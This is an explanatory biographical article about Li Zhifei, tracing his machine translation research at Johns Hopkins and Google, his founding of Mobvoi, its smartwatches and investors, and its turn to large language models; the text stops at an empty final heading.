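# Li Zhifei: from machine translation research at Johns Hopkins and Google to founding and running Mobvoi

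## Education and doctoral research in machine translation

Li Zhifei is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder, chairman and chief executive of Mobvoi (出门问问), a voice and AI company listed in Hong Kong since April 2024. Before founding it in 2012, he worked on machine translation, first as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University and then as a research scientist at Google.

According to Mobvoi's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Li's first degree was in thermal engineering, from Nanjing University of Science and Technology in July 1999. He then earned a master's in computer application technology from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (April 2002) and two doctorates in computer science, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (July 2005) and Johns Hopkins (May 2010). His main translation papers date from 2008 and 2009, when he was at the Center for Language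 and Speech Processing at Johns Hopkins. His co-authors there included Sanjeev Khudanpur, Jason Eisner and Chris Callison-Burch.

### Statistical machine translation

At the time, the main way to build a translation program was statistical. Researchers derived translation rules from large numbers of sentences that people had already translated, rather than writing out the grammar of Chinese by hand. They ran a program to work out which words in each sentence pair corresponded, then extracted rules from the matches and gave each a probability based on how often it appeared. These rules make up the translation model. A separate language model, which needs text only in the target language, estimates how likely a string of words is in, say, English. Li's systems used n-gram language models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it (two for a trigram model, four for a 5-gram model).

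To choose between candidate translations, the system multiplies each candidate's scores by weights and adds up the results. An example is a Chinese phrase that means "have diplomatic relations with North Korea", with invented scores. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Candidate | Translation model | Language model | Total, weights 1 and 0.5 | Total, weights 1 and 0.1 |
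|---|---|---|---|---|
| with North Korea have diplomatic relations | −2.0 | −9.0 | −6.5 | −2.9 |
| have diplomatic relations with North Korea | −2.5 | −6.0 | −5.5 | −3.1 |

The word-for-word version scores slightly better on the translation model but much worse as English. The fluent version wins if the language model has a weight of 0.5, but the word-for-word version wins if the weight is 0.1. So a system with good models and bad weights will still translate badly. Real systems also combine more than two scores. *Decoding in Joshua* (Li, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2009) includes a sample configuration with one weight for the language model, three for the translation model and one for output length.

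The usual measure of quality was BLEU, which compares the output with one or more human translations. It calculates the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation, takes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is too short. If the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat is on the mat", five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three four-word sequences. Because one share is zero, the sentence scores zero on its own, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are only comparable on the same test set with the same human translations. BLEU is crude because a good translation scores badly if its wording differs from the human one.

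### Joshua

Several laboratories had built translation systems whose rules could reorder whole phrases, but most did not release their software, which made results hard to repeat. In *A Scalable Decoder for Parsing-based Machine Translation*, Li and Khudanpur (2008) described a decoder for such systems and proposed to release it as open source. A decoder searches the possible translations of a sentence for the one the model scores highest. Theirs became the core of the Joshua toolkit, which Li, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2009) presented in *Joshua*. The design follows Hiero, an earlier system by David Chiang.

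Hiero's rules have gaps in them. The Joshua team's slides, Li, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2009), *Joshua*, show how a program learns one from a translated sentence about Australia, "one of the few countries that have diplomatic relations with North Korea". The Chinese for the last part runs 与 北韩 有 邦交, literally "with North Korea have diplomatic relations". The program has already matched 北韩 with "North Korea" and 邦交 with "diplomatic relations". It cuts both out and keeps what is left:

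与 X1 有 X2 → have X2 with X1

The rule now covers any two phrases that fit the gaps, and it also specifies the change in word order. A set of such rules is a synchronous context-free grammar, "synchronous" because each step builds the Chinese and English sides together. Hiero allows at most two gaps per rule, and they cannot be adjacent.

Large collections yield more rules than a computer can hold in memory. Joshua therefore indexes the training text with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in it, and extracts only the rules that could apply to the sentences it has to translate. For a French-to-English test in 2009, the team first cut the training data from 23 million sentence pairs to 1.5 million, favouring sentences that shared word sequences with the test set.

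Decoding is chart parsing. The chart has a cell for every stretch of the source sentence, and the decoder fills the cells for shorter stretches first. The example in the slides is a short Chinese sentence about the Olympics. Simple rules produce "the olympic games", "china" and "beijing". Another rule turns "X0 的 X1" into "X1 in X0", which combines the two place names into "beijing in china". A longer rule adds "will be held in" before that phrase and a full stop after it, and another puts "the olympic games" in front.

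The language model makes this computationally demanding. Inserting "beijing in china" into the gap creates new three-word sequences where the phrases meet, such as "held in beijing", and the decoder has to score them. Each chart entry therefore records its stretch of source text, its grammatical label, and the two words at each edge of its translation. For an n-gram model, it records n − 1 words at each edge. Entries with different edge words have to stay separate because they may score differently later. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, four edge words allow 10^16 combinations in a single cell.

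The decoder therefore prunes its search in two ways, both of which can lose the best translation. In beam pruning, it discards entries that score too far below the best one in their cell and keeps no more than a fixed number, which was 30 in Li and Khudanpur's speed tests. Cube pruning happens one step earlier, when the decoder combines smaller entries into larger ones. It tries promising combinations first and discards those that score a set margin below the best entry.

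Li and Khudanpur also found a way to merge the decoder's entries. An n-gram model cannot list every word sequence, so it backs off to shorter ones. If "held in beijing" is missing from its list, it takes the probability of "beijing" after "in" and multiplies it by a factor stored for "held in", or by 1 if "held in" is missing too. If an entry ends in two words and the model lists neither that pair nor any longer sequence starting with it, the earlier word cannot affect any later score. The decoder can drop that word and treat entries that differ only there as one. With a 7-gram model built from 19 million words, where backing off is common, merging found better-scoring translations in less time than keeping more entries per cell. With a trigram model built from 130 million words, it was a net loss, partly because their lookup code was slow.

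The last step is to set the weights, which Joshua does with minimum error rate training, a method by Franz Och. The program translates a development set, adjusts the single weight that raises BLEU the most, and repeats. It uses several random starting points because the search easily gets stuck in a local optimum.

For speed, Li and Khudanpur compared their Java decoder with Chiang's, written in Python, on Chinese-to-English translation. Models and pruning settings were identical.

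| Decoder | Seconds per sentence | BLEU, 2003 test | BLEU, 2005 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 26.5 | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| Java | 1.2 | 34.5 | 32.9 |
| Java, several sentences in parallel | 0.7 | 34.5 | 32.9 |

That is 22 times faster, or 38 times with parallel decoding, at practically the same quality. Some of the gain probably comes from the switch of programming language, but the comparison does not separate this from better design. Still, speed on this scale makes new experiments possible, and the pair used the decoder to translate about a million sentences for another study. They also spread a larger 7-gram language model over several servers, which raised BLEU by a full point on both tests, to 35.5 and 33.9, but the network traffic slowed decoding to 12.2 seconds per sentence.

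The 2009 toolkit paper has no speed measurements. On the French-to-English task of that year's Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, Li and colleagues scored 25.92 with the standard system and up to 26.52 with experimental methods not yet in the public release. They call this state of the art, though they report scores only for Joshua and its variants.

Li developed Joshua with others, and nine people signed the toolkit paper. The decoder is the part most clearly his, since he and Khudanpur had described it by themselves the year before. Omar Zaidan wrote up the tuning module and released it separately. Callison-Burch is credited with the French-English training text, which came from a crawl of about 40 million web files and was shared with the other participants. In the paper on the decoder, Li and colleagues thank Chris Dyer, Lane Schwartz, Jonathan Weese and Zaidan for contributions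 to the code. Many of the algorithms came from outside the group: chart parsing with a language model from Chiang, cube pruning from Chiang and Liang Huang, and suffix-array extraction from work by Adam Lopez and others.

### One sentence, many derivations

Li's more theoretical work started from a flaw in how such decoders choose a translation. A derivation is a sequence of translation rules that produces an output sentence, and the same sentence usually has many derivations. For example, "machine translation software" might come from joining three separate phrases, or from one rule with "translation" in the middle and a gap on either side. *Variational Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Li, Eisner and Khudanpur, 2009) reports that each sentence had about 115 derivations on average in the system used.

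Suppose sentence A has a single derivation with probability 0.30, and sentence B has two, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.19. Most decoders looked for the single best derivation (the Viterbi approximation), so they would output A. But B's derivations total 0.39, which makes B the more probable sentence under the model.

Adding up the derivations of one given sentence is easy, but finding the sentence with the largest sum is hard because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the input. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. One workaround, known as crunching, is to list the best 10,000 derivations and add up each sentence's derivations within that list. At 115 derivations per sentence, a list of that size can hold all the derivations of fewer than 90 sentences.

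Li, Eisner and Khudanpur kept all the derivations and simplified the distribution instead. Let p(y) be the model's total probability for output sentence y. They look for an n-gram model q, built afresh for each source sentence, that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

a standard measure of the information lost when q stands in for p. The solution is simple. The probability that q assigns to a word after a given history is the expected count of the history followed by that word, divided by the expected count of the history, where every derivation counts in proportion to its probability. The decoder can compute these counts from the chart in time proportional to the chart's size, without listing a single derivation.

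To continue the example, let A be "a dog barks" and B "the dog barks". Let the remaining 0.31 belong to "the dog is barking", divided among several small derivations. In a bigram model fitted to all of this, a sentence starts with "the" with probability 0.39 + 0.31 = 0.70 and with "a" with probability 0.30. After "dog" comes "barks" with probability 0.69 or "is" with 0.31. Every other step is certain. So:

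- "a dog barks": 0.30 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21
- "the dog barks": 0.70 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48
- "the dog is barking": 0.70 × 0.31 ≈ 0.22

These differ from the true totals, and about 0.09 goes to "a dog is barking", which no derivation produces. But B ranks first, as it should.

An n-gram model, however, favours short sentences. For the French *le chat chasse la souris* ("the cat chases the mouse"), the best output under a bigram model might be just "the mouse", since each step in it is likely. Li and his co-authors therefore pick only among sentences that the original system could produce. They also combine the n-gram models for n = 1 to 4 with the old best-derivation score and a length term, and tune the weight of each.

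On two Chinese-to-English test sets the BLEU scores were:

| Method | 2004 test | 2005 test |
|---|---|---|
| Best single derivation | 35.4 | 32.6 |
| Crunching, 10,000 derivations | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| Variational, full combination | 36.6 | 33.5 |

These gains of 1.2 and 0.9 points are statistically significant. The French-to-English gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, and included the effect of a change in how the team tuned the weights. Although a 4-gram model approximates p more closely than a bigram model does, the bigram model scored better when each was used alone (36.1 against 35.8 on the 2004 test). Li and colleagues argue that copying p more exactly brings little because p is itself an imperfect guide to what a human translator would write, while BLEU rewards correct word pairs. They also acknowledge that John DeNero, Chiang and Kevin Knight arrived at a similar method at the same time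 from a different starting point.

### Averages over all derivations

Computing expected counts is one case of averaging a quantity over every derivation in the chart. In the abstract of a talk that included a live demonstration of Joshua, Li (2009) divided the field's computations into those that need approximation, such as finding the best sentence, and those that a program can do exactly with semirings. A semiring is a set of values with its own rules for adding and multiplying. Changing the semiring lets a program compute a different quantity with the same pass over the chart.

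In the expectation semiring, which Eisner introduced in 2002, each translation rule has a pair (p, r), where p is its probability and r is p times the quantity of interest. Pairs multiply as (p₁, r₁) × (p₂, r₂) = (p₁p₂, p₁r₂ + p₂r₁) and add component by component. If the quantity is length in words, a rule with probability 0.5 that adds two words has the pair (0.5, 1.0), and one with probability 0.4 that adds three has (0.4, 1.2). Their product is (0.20, 1.0), the correct pair for a five-word derivation with probability 0.20. Adding a four-word derivation with probability 0.30, whose pair is (0.30, 1.2), gives a total of (0.50, 2.2). Dividing the second number by the first gives an average length of 4.4 words. Because derivations share parts in the chart, one pass covers exponentially many of them.

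Li and Eisner's *First- and Second-Order Expectation Semirings* (2009) extended the pair to four components. The extension also gives variances and, more usefully, gradients, which measure how an average changes as each weight changes. This made it practical to tune with minimum-risk training, which lowers the average error over all derivations, weighted by probability, and can handle thousands of weights. Minimum error rate training uses only the translation the decoder ranks first and cannot handle a large number of weights.

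In a small Chinese-to-English experiment with 40,000 sentence pairs, the usual method scored 47.7 BLEU on the test set. Minimum-risk training over the whole chart scored 48.4 with the same five weights and 48.7 with about 21,000 more. The usual method scored slightly higher on the development set, perhaps because minimum-risk training has to approximate BLEU. Li and Eisner also note that the faster, two-pass version of their computation is a form of back-propagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in neural networks.

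### After neural translation

Li was still the first author of *Joshua 2.0* (Li, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2010), which added linguistic syntax, semirings and new training methods to the toolkit. That year Joshua ranked best for German-to-English at the same annual workshop by TER, a measure based on how many edits the output needs. By then Li had finished his doctorate and gone to Google. Weese, Ganitkevitch and colleagues (2011) continued the work without him in *Joshua 3.0*. Two of the Joshua developers, Juri Ganitkevitch and Jonathan Weese, also worked with Dyer, Lopez and colleagues (2010) on cdec, another open-source toolkit that handles the same kind of grammar.

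Then the method went out of use in most places. Ojha (2018), in *English-Bhojpuri SMT System*, traces the shift to neural translation back to a handful of papers from 2013 and 2014. In a neural system, one network takes in the source sentence and predicts the translation word by word, using the source and the words produced so far, without extracted rules or a chart. Klein, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *OpenNMT*, report remarkable improvements over statistical systems, particularly when people judge the output. Their complete neural toolkit had about 4,000 lines of code, compared with more than 100,000 for Moses, the best-known statistical toolkit, and its search was much simpler.

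Most of the problems Li had worked on disappeared when neural models replaced the rules. A neural model of this kind computes the probability of a sentence as a single product of word probabilities, so there are no competing derivations to add up and no chart entries to merge or prune. Statistical systems lasted longest where translated text was scarce. Ojha's thesis, on translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, still used Moses in 2018.

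In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) applied minimum-risk training to neural networks and found significant improvements over the standard training method for several language pairs. It is hard to say how much of this derives from Li's work. David Smith and Eisner had proposed the objective for statistical translation in 2006, and Li and Eisner added a way to compute it over a whole chart, which has no use in a system without a chart.

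## From Google to Mobvoi: voice search, smartwatches and investors

### Research scientist at Google

Li worked at Google from May 2010, the month he received his Johns Hopkins doctorate, until August 2012. Little is public about those two years. According to Mobvoi's annual report for 2025, he was a research scientist who mainly developed algorithms for Google's translation model. Li has said he joined Google Research to develop Google Translate. The service was already four years old when he arrived, and neither source credits him with a particular feature or release.

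Two of his papers came out in this period, and both report research from Johns Hopkins. *Unsupervised Discriminative Language Model Training for Machine Translation using Simulated Confusion Sets* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2010) still lists the university as his affiliation. *Minimum Imputed Risk* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2011) lists Google Research, but a footnote says he did the work as a doctoral student.

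Both papers deal with a shortage of translated sentences for tuning a system's weights. Some languages and subjects have few of them, while plain English text is plentiful. The 2011 method tunes a Chinese-to-English system on English sentences alone. A second system, running from English to Chinese, guesses which Chinese sentences each English one could have come from. The first system translates the guesses back, and the program looks for the weights that minimise the average error

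(1/N) Σᵢ Σₓ p(x | yᵢ) L(δ(x), yᵢ).

Here yᵢ is one of N English sentences, p(x | yᵢ) is the probability of the Chinese guess x, δ(x) is the translation of x back into English, and L measures how far that translation is from yᵢ. If a sentence has two guesses with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and their errors are 0.2 and 0.6, it contributes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. The number of guesses grows exponentially, so the program keeps only the most probable ones or a random sample. The guesses can be mediocre Chinese, as long as translating them back produces the same kind of competing candidates as the real Chinese sentence would. Li and colleagues found that adding English-only text to ordinary tuning improved translation on two Chinese-to-English tasks.

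### Leaving Google

In a 2017 interview with China Money Network, *Google-Backed Mobvoi Dreams Of Powering Smart Hardware Revolution*, Li traced the idea for the company to 2005, when he became curious about how machines recognise speech. By the time he was at Google, mobile phones were everywhere, and he thought speaking would be a more natural way to use them than touch screens and keyboards, which he found awkward. He gave a more personal reason in Noema's 2015 report *Inside a Chinese Startup’s Smartwatch Hackathon*. He wanted to build something that had influence in China, and he thought raising money, hiring a team and understanding customers were all harder for a foreigner in the United States.

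Li incorporated Mobvoi in the Cayman Islands on 31 August 2012, according to the company's *Global Offering* (2024), the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. The name "Mobvoi" combines the first three letters of "mobile" and "voice". The Chinese name, 出门问问 (Chumen Wenwen), means roughly "ask when you go out".

Li Zhifei met his co-founder, Li Yuanyuan, while both were studying near Washington. They are not related, and the annual report for 2025 confirms that no director has a family tie to another. She has a master's in information management from the University of Maryland and worked for the software company MicroStrategy until October 2012. She became a director of Mobvoi in February 2013 and ran the business side.

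The third central figure was Xin (Mike) Lei, who had started at Google on the same day as Li. Cadell called him a founder in *Google invests in Chinese Android voice search software company Mobvoi* (2015), but according to Noema he joined as chief technology officer about eighteen months after the company started. Lei had written his doctorate on Mandarin speech recognition, according to his old department at the University of Washington (UW ECE, *Alum Mike Lei Leads Smartwatch Revolution with Company Mobvoi*, 2016). This expertise mattered a great deal because Li's own research was on translating text. In July 2015 the company issued 45.5 million shares each to the holding companies of Lei and Li Yuanyuan.

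### From an app to a watch

Mobvoi began with a voice-search app for Mandarin, similar to Apple's Siri. In 2013 it started building all the software behind such an app: signal processing to clean up the recording, speech recognition to turn it into text, language processing to work out what the user wants, and search to find an answer. Several of China's most popular apps adopted the technology, including WeChat, the ride-hailing service Didi and the restaurant guide Dianping. By October 2015 the company claimed 2 million users for its own app, according to Silicon Dragon Ventures' *Google Tiptoes Back Into China With Funding of Startup*.

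Li told China Money Network that the app's weakness was that people had to find, download and open it, then press a button, before they could ask anything. He therefore looked for devices on which speech would be more useful and settled on the smartwatch.

The Chinese market also had a gap because Android Wear, Google's operating system for watches, relied on Google's voice search, which China blocked. Lei told UW ECE that the most popular model, Motorola's Moto 360, did not work in China without software to get around the block. In the second half of 2014, Mobvoi developed a replacement system, Ticwear, which it installed on the Moto 360 and improved with weekly feedback from users. More than 30,000 people had downloaded it by the time Wareable (2015) described the project. To create apps for Ticwear, the company held a 24-hour competition for its programmers at a hotel outside Beijing in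 April 2015. Eight of the nine teams produced a workable mock-up, including one that let a speaker change slides with a flick of the wrist.

Lei said the team decided to build its own watch because it needed control of the hardware to improve the experience. Nobody at Mobvoi had made hardware before. Nokia was laying off staff in Beijing at the time, and Li's team worked from Nokia's office there and hired many of its experienced engineers. The team also had to get used to a slower pace, since a new device takes months and can't be put online like software. The design firm frog was working on concept sketches by November 2014, according to its *Designing the First Generation Mobvoi Smartwatch Ticwatch*. The TicWatch launched in June 2015 and raised more than US$1.2 million in two weeks on the crowdfunding site of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Besides speech and a touch screen, it had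 a touch strip on its right side for zooming and changing the volume, as China Daily's *Creating smartwatch for Chinese market* (2015) described.

An English-language version followed in 2016 and passed its US$50,000 Kickstarter target within ten minutes. Li told Taipei Times (2016) that he expected to sell about 50,000 in the first year after the American launch, helping to bring total revenue from the watch to US$100 million in 2017. In the 2017 interview he put sales at 200,000 to 300,000 watches a year in China, where the price was RMB999, and around 100,000 abroad. Foreign sales had therefore exceeded his forecast, but the revenue target looks out of reach. Even 300,000 watches at RMB999 come to only about US$46 million, so each watch sold abroad would have had to bring in about US$540 to meet the target.

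By then Mobvoi had extended the same approach to other situations where people's hands are busy or a screen is inconvenient. In 2016 it launched a car rear-view mirror with voice navigation, messaging and entertainment. Smart speakers followed, and Li named wireless earphones as a likely next product. He ruled out smartphones because competition was fierce and people were too used to touching the screen.

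### The investors

Between February 2013 and September 2019, investors paid US$232.6 million for preferred shares in seven rounds. Some of the money in the December 2013 round went to selling shareholders. The preferred shares carried redemption rights, so the company might have to buy them back. According to the prospectus, the general purpose of all seven rounds was to fund research and development, expansion and working capital. Google and Volkswagen also had more specific aims.

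| Round | Agreement | Investors | US$ million | Valuation after the round, US$ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 February 2013 | Sequoia China (now HongShan), ZhenFund | 1.6 | 5.1 | General |
| A-1 | 6 December 2013 | SIG, Sequoia China, ZhenFund | 8.2 | 34.2 | General |
| A-2 | 29 January 2015 | Perfect Optronics, Everon Resources | 6.0 | 101.5 | General |
| B | 24 July 2015 | GoerTek | 20.0 | 150.8 | General |
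| C | 19 October 2015 | Google | 40.0 | 272.8 | General; also wearables, in-car products and robotics |
| D-1 | 30 March 2017 | Volkswagen | 140.0 | 744.3 | General; also AI for cars |
| D-2 | 22 September 2019 | Volkswagen (15.0), Google (1.9) | 16.9 | 756.7 | General |

Sequoia China and ZhenFund are venture capital firms, SIG belongs to the American trading firm Susquehanna, and GoerTek makes acoustic components. In ZhenFund's *Mobvoi Successfully Lists On the Main Board of the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2024), founding partner Anna Fang recalled meeting Li in Silicon Valley and backing him when Mobvoi was "just a demo app". ZhenFund says it led that first round, but judging by the share numbers in the prospectus, Sequoia China bought about five times as much.

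Press reports of the early rounds differ from the filing. *Mobvoi looks to mobilise $100m in funding* (Heles, 2019) dates the first investment to 2012 and credits SIG with a US$10 million round in 2014. *Google invests in VC-backed Chinese start-up Mobvoi* (Liu, 2015) puts the Google round at US$75 million, which is roughly the total of all five rounds up to then. Google itself invested US$40 million for a stake of just under 15%.

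The deal was Google's first direct investment in China since 2010, when it withdrew its search engine in a dispute over censorship. Li said that Google wanted to launch Android Wear in China and needed a local company to supply the voice search, and "that's why Google invested in us". Lei added that Ticwear had brought Mobvoi to the attention of the Android Wear team. In AFP's *Google invests in Chinese artificial intelligence firm* (2015), Google's head of corporate development, Don Harrison, praised Mobvoi's "very unique speech and natural language processing technologies" and its early growth. Among journalists, Nusca (2015) linked the deal to Google's wish for a stronger position in Chinese search, and Cadell took it as a sign that Google was serious about returning to the country.

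The order of events fits Li's account. The two companies agreed to work together in March 2015, Mobvoi's voice search became available on the Moto 360 in September, and the investment followed in October. Google may also have been considering a wider return to China, but buying a minority stake that left Mobvoi's managers in control was a small step towards that. In 2016, Li acknowledged that the "Google label" had helped with marketing but insisted that the company's main advantage was its technology.

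### Volkswagen

On 30 March 2017 Volkswagen signed two agreements with Mobvoi, one to buy shares and one to set up a 50:50 joint venture for AI in cars. The rear-view mirror would be the venture's first product, and Li expected voice-controlled dashboards in Volkswagen's Chinese cars to follow.

Volkswagen's investment was widely reported as US$180 million, but reports disagreed about where the money went. TechNode's *AI startup Mobvoi secures $180M series D backed by Volkswagen Group China* (2017) treated all of it as an investment in Mobvoi, while China Daily's *Short torque* (2017) treated it as funding for the joint venture. According to the prospectus, Volkswagen paid US$140 million for Mobvoi shares. The other US$40 million was probably its contribution to the venture, though the filing does not give that amount. Press estimates of Mobvoi's value were also higher than the US$744 million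 in the prospectus. Gardner Business Media's *VW Partners with Beijing Tech Company on AI for Cars* repeated a figure of nearly US$1 billion.

On 7 June 2017, the day Volkswagen's investment was settled, Mobvoi bought back some shares from its leaders' holding companies. It paid US$1.3 million each to Li Zhifei's and Li Yuanyuan's companies, and US$1.4 million to Lei's.

The venture spent about RMB253 million on research and development from 2017 to 2021 and built up more than 250 patents and patent applications. In 2021 it had revenue of RMB63 million and a net loss of RMB37 million. That December the partners agreed to separate. Volkswagen bought Mobvoi's stake in the venture for US$15 million, and Mobvoi bought back all of Volkswagen's shares for US$17 million, a deal completed in September 2022. Volkswagen had paid US$155 million for those shares over two rounds, so it recovered about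 11% of its money. Neither stake was independently valued. According to the prospectus, the price of the shares partly reflected the venture's strategic value to Volkswagen, which now solely owned technology it could install in millions of cars. Mobvoi remained free to sell voice systems to other carmakers.

Meanwhile, an unsuccessful move into education had complicated the shareholdings. In September 2020 Mobvoi bought Geekstar, which taught children to code, and Zhixue, which taught English, paying for both with new shares. SIG was among the sellers of both companies. To keep Volkswagen's stake from shrinking, Li's holding company gave Volkswagen 69.7 million shares without payment. In early 2022, citing changes in the training industry, Mobvoi gave up 60% of Geekstar and all of Zhixue, and took back some of the shares it had issued. Li's holding company received 69.7 million new shares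 that September, on the day Volkswagen completed its exit.

### The case for selling hardware

Li joked on WeChat in 2017 that the best plan for a Chinese AI company was to become an internet celebrity and then open an online shop. He was not handsome enough and his Mandarin was terrible, he said, so he would sell premium hardware instead. His serious argument was that a company selling AI services to other businesses can grow only by winning more orders, so it has to compete on price and its margins shrink. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent could offer the same services for free, and the image-recognition company Face++ already gave away its basic version. A company with its own devices becomes known to the people who use them, can earn money from each device in several ways and can grow much faster.

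But hardware has price wars too. Mobvoi's smart speaker cost RMB1,399, while Xiaomi, known for selling at almost no profit, charged RMB299 for its own. Xiaomi also sold air purifiers, rice cookers and hundreds of other products that its speaker could control. Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com had speakers on sale or on the way.

Li replied that he was selling to different, high-end customers. Some smartwatches in China cost only RMB200 or RMB300, yet Mobvoi was among the top three sellers at RMB999. He also argued that other manufacturers made more than 80% of Xiaomi's devices, and that Xiaomi could not combine algorithms, software and hardware as Mobvoi did.

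The watch sales show that some people would pay more, but they are weaker evidence for speakers, because buyers choose a speaker partly by how many other devices it can control. Li's objection to selling services also applies to hardware, since a large company that can give away software can sell a speaker at cost. Li did not rely on consumers alone. He described partnerships with established manufacturers as another workable model, and besides the Volkswagen deal he had an agreement to install smart-home devices in buildings by the developer China Resources Land.

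Mobvoi's later accounts give no sign that the bet on hardware succeeded. In 2022 all its devices and accessories brought in RMB197 million, about 39% of revenue. The prices and volumes Li gave in 2017 imply watch sales of at least RMB200 million a year in China alone, although retailers would have kept part of that.

In the same interview, Li predicted that within five or ten years most devices would be voice-enabled devices instead of mobile phones, and that most other companies' voice technology would run on Mobvoi's software and devices. The ten years end in 2027. People now commonly control devices by speech, but largely on phones and alongside them, and phones remain the main personal device. According to its prospectus, Mobvoi had 1.4% of China's market for voice and language software in 2022, the third-largest share.

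## The turn to large language models and the Hong Kong listing

### From UCLAI to Sequence Monkey

Mobvoi began moving into generative AI in 2020, when smart devices still brought in 83% of its revenue. That year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next). According to KrASIA's *Sequence Monkey*, Mobvoi saw the potential of AI-generated content (AIGC) and began to develop its own model. It named the model UCLAI, which it explains as "general Chinese-language AI". UCLAI could only read and write text.

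OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 Li announced that he would build a Chinese equivalent. Caixin's *Chinese AI Firm Gunning for ChatGPT* (2024) reports that he wanted to create a Chinese version of ChatGPT, while TechNode's *Google-backed Mobvoi rolls out ChatGPT rival* (2023) describes the goal as a Chinese version of OpenAI, which would be a much larger undertaking. Mobvoi's listing prospectus reflects this ambition, as the file name printed on its cover includes the words "Project ReOpenAI".

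Mobvoi launched its model Sequence Monkey (序列猴子) on 20 April 2023. Li put its size at tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. GPT-3, by then almost three years old, has 175 billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to quality, because a smaller model trained on more or better text can outperform a larger one. KrASIA lists six abilities for Sequence Monkey (knowledge, dialogue, mathematics, logic, reasoning and planning) but gives no scores that would allow comparison with rival models. The term "large model" isn't very informative either, because the glossary in Mobvoi's draft filing applies it to anything with more than 1 billion parameters.

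The main technical change was from many models to one. Until 2023 Mobvoi ran separate models for speech, images, text and digital presenters, and chained them together. For a video with a presenter, for example, one model turned the script into speech and others generated and animated the figure. Maintaining them all was expensive, and a weak model early in the chain degraded the output of later ones. Mobvoi replaced them with Sequence Monkey, a single model that could also generate images, 3D content and speech, and recognise speech. Mobvoi reports that synthetic voices became more natural and that presenters' lips matched their words better, but it gives no measurements of these gains.

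In a draft of the prospectus, Mobvoi (2024) also described how it adapts its models to a new language. It collects text in that language from the internet or buys a dataset, retrains the model on this data, and tests the result for accuracy, fluency and nuance. It also planned to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which customers' reactions to a model's output would guide further training. Better output would attract more users, who would supply more feedback.

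Mobvoi's research budget was small for a company that wanted to be China's OpenAI. It spent RMB155 million (about US$22 million) on research and development in 2023, which also had to cover watches and car systems. About 180 of its roughly 330 employees worked in research and development.

### Dubbing, writing and digital humans

Mobvoi sold its AIGC products mainly by subscription to people who make videos and other online content.

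| Product | Use | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Moyin Workshop (魔音工坊) | Turns text into speech for videos | 2020 |
| Mozhuan Writing (魔撰写作) | Writes and rewrites text | 2022 |
| Weta365 (奇妙元) | Makes videos and livestreams with digital humans | 2022 |
| DupDub | Combines these tools for users abroad | 2022 |
| Qi Miao Wen (奇妙文) | Adds dialogue to the writing tool | November 2023 |
| AI Ask365 | Creates digital staff for companies | November 2023 |

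The dubbing tool has thousands of voice styles, and users can make a voice sound calm, sad or happy, or describe a new one in words. Weta365 had more than 100 digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters that speak a script. It could also turn the script of a PowerPoint presentation into a video. Weta365 used the dubbing tool for its voices, and the dubbing tool had the writing tool built in.

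Mobvoi calls Moyin Workshop the first commercial application of AIGC in China. Whether it was the first depends on how AIGC is defined, because companies had already sold text-to-speech software for many years.

In April 2024, Mobvoi was still testing two other products, both of which needed regulatory approval. One was Yan Zhi Hua (言之画), a drawing tool that KrASIA lists among the products built on Sequence Monkey. The other was Yuan365, which makes short videos with one click. Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and take responsibility for the content.

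Revenue from AIGC products grew 17-fold, from RMB6.8 million in 2021 to RMB117.6 million in 2023, and the gross margin was 92%. Gross profit from these products rose by RMB73 million in 2023, but the company's selling and marketing costs rose by RMB54 million. Mobvoi attributed the increase in costs mainly to higher fees for the channels that brought in AIGC users and a higher cost per paying customer.

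It is also unclear how many customers stayed. By April 2024 about 865,000 people had paid for an AIGC product at some point, and Mobvoi counted "over one million" payments. If the number of payments was close to a million, most customers had paid only once. Mobvoi had about 46,000 paying users in January 2024.

### Li's statements before and after the listing

Li promised a Chinese ChatGPT and remarked on the size of Sequence Monkey a year or more before the listing on 24 April 2024. Pandaily's *Mobvoi Successfully Goes Public and Become the “First Stock of AIGC* reported that, in his speech that day, he said the company's mission had remained "defining the next generation human-machine interaction" from voice assistants through hardware to large models. He also said: "Technology followers believe because they see it; technology innovators see it because they believe."

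After the listing, his emphasis moved from models to AI agents, software that plans and carries out a task in several steps. He did not mention Sequence Monkey in his chairman's statement in Mobvoi's 2025 annual report. He expected the company's assistant software to advance in 2026 from "understanding questions and answering" to "autonomous execution", and he wanted the company itself to work as a combination of "Human Employees × AI Agent".

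Mobvoi presents artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a company goal in its listing documents. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The draft prospectus includes a diagram with the slogan "Make AGI accessible" and describes AGI as "a revolutionary frontier in AI". Li's holding company is named Mobvoi AGI Limited.

In its prospectus, Mobvoi warned investors that misuse of AI, by the company or by others, could damage its reputation and business. It also planned to spend money on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. These are commercial risks, and the prospectus gives the company's position on them, which is not necessarily Li's personal view.

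### The offering

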